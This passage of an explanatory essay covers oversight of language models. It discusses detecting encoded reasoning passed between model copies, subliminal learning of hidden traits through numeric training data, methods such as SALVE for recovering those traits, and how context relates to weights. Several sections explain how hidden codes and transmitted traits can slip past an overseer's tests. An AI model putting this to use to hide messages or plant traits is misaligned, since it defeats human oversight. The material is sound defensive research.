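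The overseer can start by comparing how the copy behaves after reading the original message and after reading a paraphrase. Suppose it approves 80% of payments after the original, but 30% after either a paraphrase with the same plain meaning or no message. Something in the original wording probably caused the extra approvals. The overseer now knows one effect of the message, but not how the wording produces it.

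Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports a related test. The researchers had a model paraphrase 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a different model. They trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had nearly the same accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, so the exact wording of the reasoning seems to have contributed little. The reasoning itself was useful, since a model trained to answer without writing any did poorly.

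Such tests can mislead in either direction. If a hidden message survives paraphrasing, the behaviour won't change. A paraphrase can also change the behaviour when there is no hidden message, by removing legitimate steps or distracting the model. When Anthropic asked the model to divide its reasoning into blocks, without paraphrasing, its accuracy on MATH fell by 7%. Anwar and colleagues add that a base model may not learn a code from a limited number of examples, even if the original model used it. Equal scores would then be weak evidence that there was no code.

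An overseer with the weights and the context can also inspect the copy's hidden states. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in a simple letter-substitution cipher and answer in English. They then tried to translate its reasoning without using the cipher.

Fang and Marks used a technique called the logit lens. It takes the step that turns a model's final hidden states into logits and applies it to hidden states from earlier layers, to show which tokens score highest there. Around layer 58, the logit lens tended to give high scores to the English version of the word that the model was about to write in cipher. Fang and Marks collected the highest-scoring tokens, removed repetitions, and had a small language model turn them into readable paragraphs. Keeping only tokens with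 high scores gave the best translations.

This worked on 50 questions that each took two steps of reasoning, such as finding the state where a famous person was born and then its capital. But the cipher corresponds letter by letter to English, and the training changed the model only slightly. Fang and Marks caution that a code that developed during reinforcement learning might be more complex and less closely tied to English.

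### Subliminal learning

Text from one copy can also affect another by becoming its training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
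2. They have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that GPT-4.1 students trained on numbers from a teacher that favored owls chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. The trait usually passed only when the teacher and student shared the same underlying model. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu*, it did not pass when the researchers showed the outputs to a model without training it on them.

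Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for the role of shared weights. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's hidden states in a fairly consistent direction, which a list of numbers called a steering vector can describe. The shift also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, its hidden states shift in a similar direction, and it too comes to prefer cats.

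To test this, the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's hidden states while it wrote the numbers. The students then acquired almost none of the trait, even though the instruction was still in the teacher's context. The researchers also checked whether each model's vector helped it predict numbers from a teacher with the same trait. The vectors usually helped when the numbers came from the same model, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model. So the same number can be a trace of the trait in one model and not in another.

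*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, reports that the numbers that most affect a trait vary between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different seeds. This variation makes it hard to filter the data with a fixed list of suspicious numbers.

An overseer who has the starting weights, the data and the training method can train another student and see what it learns, but they also have to test it in the right context. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with the model's standard system prompt in place. In the most affected group, 50.4% of answers mentioned wolves when the test used the same system prompt. This fell to 12.9% with an empty system prompt, not far above the 8.9% for a model that hadn't trained on the numbers. An overseer who tested these students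 only with an empty prompt could easily have missed the trait.

Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers and got a stronger effect than with standard LoRA training. So the effect doesn't require LoRA, though it clearly depends on how the student learns.

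Using a different model as the student isn't a complete safeguard either. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects.

### Sampling noise in the data

Subliminal learning usually takes tens of thousands of examples, perhaps because small datasets contain too little information about the trait, or because they contain enough but with too much noise. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, separated these explanations by giving the teacher a known steering vector and measuring how closely the student recovered it.

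Some students learned from the tokens the teacher wrote, and others from the probabilities it gave every possible token at the same positions. A few hundred lists were enough to recover the vector almost exactly from the probabilities, but recovery from the written tokens alone was much less accurate, even with tens of thousands of lists. Small datasets can therefore contain enough information to recover the vector, but random sampling makes that information hard to extract.

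Suppose the vector has two components of size 1, and the second affects the numbers only a hundredth as strongly as the first. To recover the second, training has to magnify its signal 100 times, which also magnifies the sampling noise. In Chen and colleagues' model, 100 independent tokens would give a typical error of 0.1 for the first component and 1 for the second, as large as the component itself. With 10,000 tokens, the errors would be 0.01 and 0.1. The full probabilities have no sampling noise, so magnifying their signal would not introduce this error.

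An overseer who can observe the teacher should therefore record its probabilities as well as its text. The overseer can't recalculate them later from the original weights alone, because the probabilities also depend on the teacher's instruction or steering vector.

### Putting a hidden trait into words

Training another student shows the overseer only the behaviours they think to test for. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues presented SALVE, a method that tries to describe the trait directly. It leaves the original weights unchanged and looks for a system prompt that makes the data as probable as possible.

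In theory, with unlimited data sampled from the teacher's full probabilities, no other prompt can fit better than the one the teacher had. Hu and colleagues extend the injectivity theorem for hidden states to show that, with probability 1, no other prompt fits equally well. But finding this prompt is a difficult search, so SALVE looks for an approximation:

1. It puts 128 adjustable lists of numbers in place of the system prompt and adjusts them to fit the data.
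2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model describe these lists in words.
3. It builds up the description one sentence at a time. In each round, it tries many possible next sentences, tests how well each resulting prompt fits a sample of the data, and keeps the best four.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on lists of numbers from a Qwen model that they had instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, SALVE recovered a prompt that named the right animal. Seven standard prompt-search methods never recovered the right animal, and an earlier method that also asks the model to describe such lists succeeded in 7 runs. For one cat dataset, SALVE produced a prompt about an enthusiastic assistant "with a profound love for cats". The wording differed from the original instruction, but an overseer could have learned from it that the model had been instructed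 to love cats.

Two Llama models showed almost no subliminal learning under standard training, but SALVE could still usually identify the preferred animal from their teachers' numbers. When Hu and colleagues changed the students' training, these models acquired the preferences too. An overseer who trained one student, saw no change and declared the data safe could therefore be wrong.

The method was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its trait with a steering vector instead of an instruction. In about a third of those runs, SALVE evaluated a prompt that named the animal but selected another that fitted the data better. A short prompt may be unable to express everything a steering vector does.

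The descriptions can also contain invented details. In a different test, the researchers selected real training data to make models excessively agreeable. One recovered prompt reflected this in an instruction to avoid saying anything negative about people, but it also included a line about being very judgmental about carbs. On randomly selected data, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts, so false alarms seem to be rare. However, a single prompt may describe only a dataset's strongest effect, so an overseer who finds a harmless love of cats could miss a weaker, more dangerous trait in the same data.

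## In-context learning and the line between procedure and input

In the subliminal learning experiments, the teacher model's preference for cats came from an instruction in its context, while the student's came from its weights. If weights belong to the decision procedure and context is an input, the same preference comes from an input in the teacher and from the procedure in the student. It is therefore unclear whether someone who has a language model's weights has its decision procedure.

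The question is sharper when the context contains labelled examples. Here are two prompts that end with the same unlabelled film review.

| Review | Label in prompt A | Label in prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| "A delight from start to finish" | Positive | Negative |
| "Two hours I will never get back" | Negative | Positive |
| "I laughed all the way home" | ? | ? |

A model that follows the examples answers "positive" to prompt A and "negative" to prompt B, applying opposite rules with the same weights. In-context learning means picking up a task from the context without any change to the weights.

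### Experiments with swapped labels

Models don't always follow the examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 32 examples in each prompt for tasks with two possible labels, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. They swapped the labels in the examples but marked the answers against the original labels. A model that ignored the swap would keep its usual score, and one that followed it perfectly would score close to zero.

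OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% with swapped ones, so it gave the swapped answer more than three-quarters of the time. The largest GPT-3 model fell only to about 50%, the score for guessing. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%, but the Flan-PaLM models, which were further trained on tasks phrased as instructions, never did clearly worse than guessing.

When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the Flan-PaLM models did better than the PaLM models, so instruction training hadn't made them worse at learning from examples in general. It seems to have strengthened that ability, but to have strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of words even more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels made them much better at following swapped labels, although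 the training had included no swapped labels.

Small recent models still perform poorly when the labels are swapped. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Given eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly when the examples had ordinary labels and 47.4% when the labels were swapped. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples can refine a label's meaning for such a model but can't redefine it. That seems too strong, because about half of the answers followed the new labels, and the effect was still growing as the number of examples rose from one to eight.

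Other 2025 tests gave mixed results. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested learned swapped labels on tasks about understanding a passage, including models that don't use attention, the usual way of combining information from different parts of a text. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to judge whether a series of steps led back to the starting point, answering "no" if it did and "yes" if it didn't. The model did very badly when given only examples. Neither this result nor Krishna Kumar's is strong evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

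### Building an input into a program

Computer scientists encountered the general problem in the 1930s. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, its program is a finite list of instructions. Each instruction specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, given the machine's current state and the symbol it reads. This list is itself a string of symbols, so another machine can read it. Alan Turing described a universal machine that takes any machine's program and data as input and produces the same result as that machine.

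The s-m-n theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, concerns the reverse step. For any program p that takes two inputs, x and y, there is a mechanical way to turn p and a chosen x into a new program q that takes only y, such that

q(y) = p(x, y)

If p multiplies two numbers and x is 3, then q triples a number. We can write q as a program that sets x to 3 and then runs p. We don't need to understand p or run it to write q.

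A language model offers several places to build in an input. Its runtime, the code that does the arithmetic, can run many different models.

| Program | Inputs that remain |
|---|---|
| Runtime | Weights, labelled examples, new review |
| Runtime with the weights built in | Labelled examples, new review |
| Runtime with the weights and examples built in | New review |

All three are full programs, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the others. Someone who has the weights has the program in the second row but not the one in the third. The third program sorts reviews by a definite rule, and they don't know which examples to build into it. Harsanyi used the same freedom to choose what counts as input when he turned unknown payoffs into unknown inputs to a known function.

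However, the program the theorem provides still stores the examples as text, places them before each new review and runs the original model, so the examples don't become part of the weights.

### Counting bits on both sides of the line

Perhaps the shortest description of a model would show where its procedure ends. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a text or a program, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because adding a translator of fixed length turns any program in one language into a program in another.

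Moving information between program and data also barely changes the total number of bits. For example, a model might have 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 128 billion bits, and a context of 1,000 tokens at 17 bits each, or 17,000 bits. An engineer could store the weights as a program and the context as data, or combine them in one program. The combined program needs an extra instruction to run the weights on the context, but if the format of each part marks where it ends, this instruction has the same length for all weights and contexts. Treating both parts as data for a universal program also adds only a fixed number of bits. The total therefore can't be used to decide where the line between program and data belongs.

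Mathematicians can usually ignore the constant because it becomes negligible for long enough objects, but here it can be too large to ignore. In a programming language that already included the model's weights, the program that sorts reviews would need little more than the 17,000 bits of context. In an ordinary language, it might need another 128 billion bits for the weights, so the constant could be more than seven million times as large as the context.

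Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, deliberately uses the model itself as the language, so the weights cost nothing. For a model that answers without reasoning first, the prompt contributes

log₂ (probability of the output with the prompt / probability without it)

bits to a particular output. Suppose a model calls an enthusiastic review "negative" 2% of the time without examples and 80% of the time after swapped examples. The examples then contribute log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, to that answer. If they leave the probability of "Paris" unchanged when someone asks for the capital of France, they contribute nothing there.

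### Does the context select a rule or teach one?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that examples help a model work out what kind of document it is continuing. A biography usually gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model that has learned this pattern can read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", infer that the text is listing nationalities, and continue with "Polish".

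Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept. If the model has learned its training distribution exactly, then

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Swapped labels are consistent with this account. Suppose the odds against "negative" meaning praise start at 1,000 to 1, and each swapped example is four times as likely under swapped labels as under normal ones. After five examples the odds are about even, and after ten they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the swap. A model would then need more examples to infer a swap than to infer a task that started with better odds.

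*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found, in a test on financial news with three labels, that the model needed many more examples to adopt swapped labels than to adopt a persona. A formula based on belief updating predicted the probability of a swapped label with a correlation of 0.96 on data not used to fit it.

Xie and colleagues proved that, as examples accumulate, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one under two conditions. The right concept must be among those behind the training documents, and each example must provide enough evidence for that concept to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's odd format. (A real biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".) Their theory doesn't explain why, in their experiments on artificial data, larger models learned better from examples than smaller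 ones that predicted the training data equally well. Krishna Kumar also cites a 2024 finding that in-context learning breaks consistency rules that exact Bayesian updating would obey.

On this account, the weights already contain every rule the model might apply, and the context selects one. On another account, the model works out a new rule from the examples by a process like training.

The usual way to train a model is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Take the rule y = Wx, with W starting at 0, and two examples, in which x = 1 goes with y = 2 and x = 2 goes with y = 4. For squared error, one step changes W by

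ΔW = −(η/N) × (sum over the examples of (Wx − y) × x)

where N is the number of examples and η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.4, the change is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2. The rule becomes y = 2x, which predicts 6 for x = 3.

An attention layer can get the same answer without changing a weight. It multiplies each example's x by the new x to measure how relevant the example is, multiplies the result by the example's y, then adds up the products and scales the sum by 0.2. This gives 0.2 × (1 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 6. If the examples' y values are −2 and −4 instead, the same layer predicts −6, which fits the rule y = −2x rather than y = 2x.

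von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how to build such a layer for inputs of any size. They then trained single layers on randomly generated problems of this kind and found that the layers arrived at essentially the same weights. Their layers used linear attention, which leaves out a step found in ordinary language models, and they expected the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

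Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) conclude in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis for real language models. The layers had trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on, whereas language models train on ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the constructed weights would include tables that were more than 99.99% zeros, but the real tables contain far fewer values near zero. Gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but language models often answer differently when the examples are reordered. Shen and colleagues also found that seeing examples in context changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities differently than training on them did.

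### Rewriting a context as a change of weights

A result from 2025 needs no theory of how models learn. In each layer of a standard language model, attention combines information from the context and passes a list of numbers to a small network. The network's first step multiplies this list by a table of weights, W. Let a be the list for the current token without the context, and a_C the list with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the layer gives the same output without the context if W changes by

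ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), which is exactly what the network loses when the context is missing. The change has rank one, meaning that every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same list. Of all the changes that would restore the input to the rest of the network, it is the smallest, measured by the sum of the squares of its entries.

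Suppose each quantity is a single number, W is 4, and the context raises the attention output for some token from 2 to 3. The network then computes 4 × 3 = 12. To get 12 from the attention output without the context, which is 2, W would have to be 6, an increase of 2. The formula gives the same increase, 4 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 2.

This equation is for a simplified layer. Real layers also add their input to their output, and Dherin and colleagues give a fuller version of the equation that accounts for this with a second correction. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position and every layer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends it to complete models with the designs of Gemma, Llama and several others.

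Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They asked it for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and changed the weights instead. With 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model chose the same token as the prompted original at every step. With a common 16-bit format, the two matched on 87.5% of tokens. A version of the method designed for low precision raised this to 100%.

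The main limit is that the change depends on the current token. Suppose the same context raises the attention output for another token from 5 to 6. The network should compute 24, so W has to be 4.8, not 6. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore calculated new weights for each token of the forecast. They also had to run the original model with the full prompt first to find out what the altered model should produce, so someone without the prompt can't calculate the change.

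The equation also doesn't show that a model trains itself as it reads. The computer never calculates ΔW in ordinary use, and the equation also holds for an untrained network with random weights. Infinitely many other weight changes would produce the same output. Dherin and colleagues did find some evidence of a closer connection to training in small models that learned numerical rules from examples. The implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real training and reduced errors in a similar way.

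### Training the context into the weights

A permanent change to W has to work for many tokens at once. Dherin and colleagues look for the single change that comes closest to the ideal changes for a set of sample queries. In the single-number example, the best compromise between 6 and 4.8 is about 4.97, which gives 9.9 instead of 12 for the first token and 24.8 instead of 24 for the second.

They call such a fixed change a thought patch. In tests of a one-layer model on simple numerical tasks, a patch based on a few queries worked well for those queries but poorly for others. As the number of sample queries rose towards 100, the patch became nearly as accurate on new queries as on the ones used to make it. This is encouraging, but a long conversation is much harder to compress than a numerical rule.

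Ordinary training can also put a context's content into the weights, and this sometimes works better than supplying it in the context. On the task with swapped yes and no answers, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* found that models did much better after training on examples than with examples in the context alone. They did best when trained on examples and also given some in the context. Subliminal learning is a less obvious way for a context to reach the weights.

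An overseer who gets the new weights then has the information too, but it may be harder to read. Anyone can see the swapped labels in prompt B. In the weights, the same rule is a small difference among billions of numbers, and the overseer may notice it only by testing how the model labels reviews.

### What an overseer with only the weights has

One response is that there is no real line between procedure and input. The s-m-n theorem lets a programmer move any input into the program, and the equation for ΔW similarly expresses input as a change to the network's weights. On this view, an overseer with only the weights can't claim to know the agent's rule, just as someone with a Python interpreter can't claim to know a program they haven't seen.

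The mathematics is right, but the comparison understates how much an overseer can learn from the weights. A computer can apply either labelling rule equally well when a Python program specifies it. The Flan-PaLM models were worse at applying one of the rules, and an overseer could have discovered that by testing the weights, without seeing any user's context. Converting the context to weights also requires the context, so an overseer who lacks the context can't use the conversion to recover it.

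The line between procedure and input can instead depend on who has the information and how long it lasts, as it did for Ada's and Ben's locks. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) describes information from training as in the weights and information from an input as in the activations, the temporary numbers a model calculates as it runs, but calls this a slight oversimplification. Many copies of a model can share the same weights for months, while each has its own context.

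This division is useful to an overseer because a test of the weights on a given context applies to every copy that gets that context, so the overseer needs to run it only once. The overseer must keep recording the contexts, though, and repeat the tests whenever someone trains the model further. The line between procedure and input depends on the system. A system prompt that a company gives every copy for a year behaves much like part of the procedure, and weights trained for one customer may be as private as that customer's messages.

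The distinction may also be a matter of degree, depending on how much of the behaviour the context determines. An overseer can check this with a table of contexts and actions, like the one for the delivery robot. If the model refuses a request in every row, the weights probably determine the refusal. If it labels a review differently after prompts A and B, the overseer needs to know which prompt it received.

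*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) shows why much of a model's behavior may depend on its weights even when the context is given. In the paper's example, pain varies continuously from 0 to 1, but patients report it on a ten-point scale, so patients at 0.61 and 0.68 both report 7. If their messages are otherwise the same, a model can't tell them apart, however it is trained. How it treats a patient who reports 7 depends on the weights, so an overseer can find out by testing the model.

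Pass's measure gives the context's contribution to an output in bits, and a version for models that reason before answering also counts the reasoning a prompt saves. In that version, a 10-bit contribution from a prompt typically means that reproducing the output takes about 1,000 times fewer tokens. But the number of bits doesn't measure importance. As Pass points out, if a prompt makes a model add a long random string to a mathematical proof, the measure counts every bit of the string as the prompt's contribution, even if the prompt contributed nothing to the proof. In contrast, someone who thinks prompts A and B are equally likely is missing only one bit, yet that bit can reverse the label on every review.

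It therefore seems best to combine the last two approaches and ask both which behaviours the context can change and how long each context lasts. Suppose an overseer has the weights of text-davinci-002 and knows that its prompt is equally likely to have ordinary or swapped labels. The overseer reads a plainly enthusiastic review and sees the model label it "negative". Based on the model's average scores, that answer has a probability of about 78% after swapped labels and 10% after ordinary ones, so the odds of a swap rise to about 8 to 1. If the same examples stay in the context, a second such answer raises the odds to roughly 64 to 1. If each review comes with a new set of examples, the overseer starts again at even odds each time.
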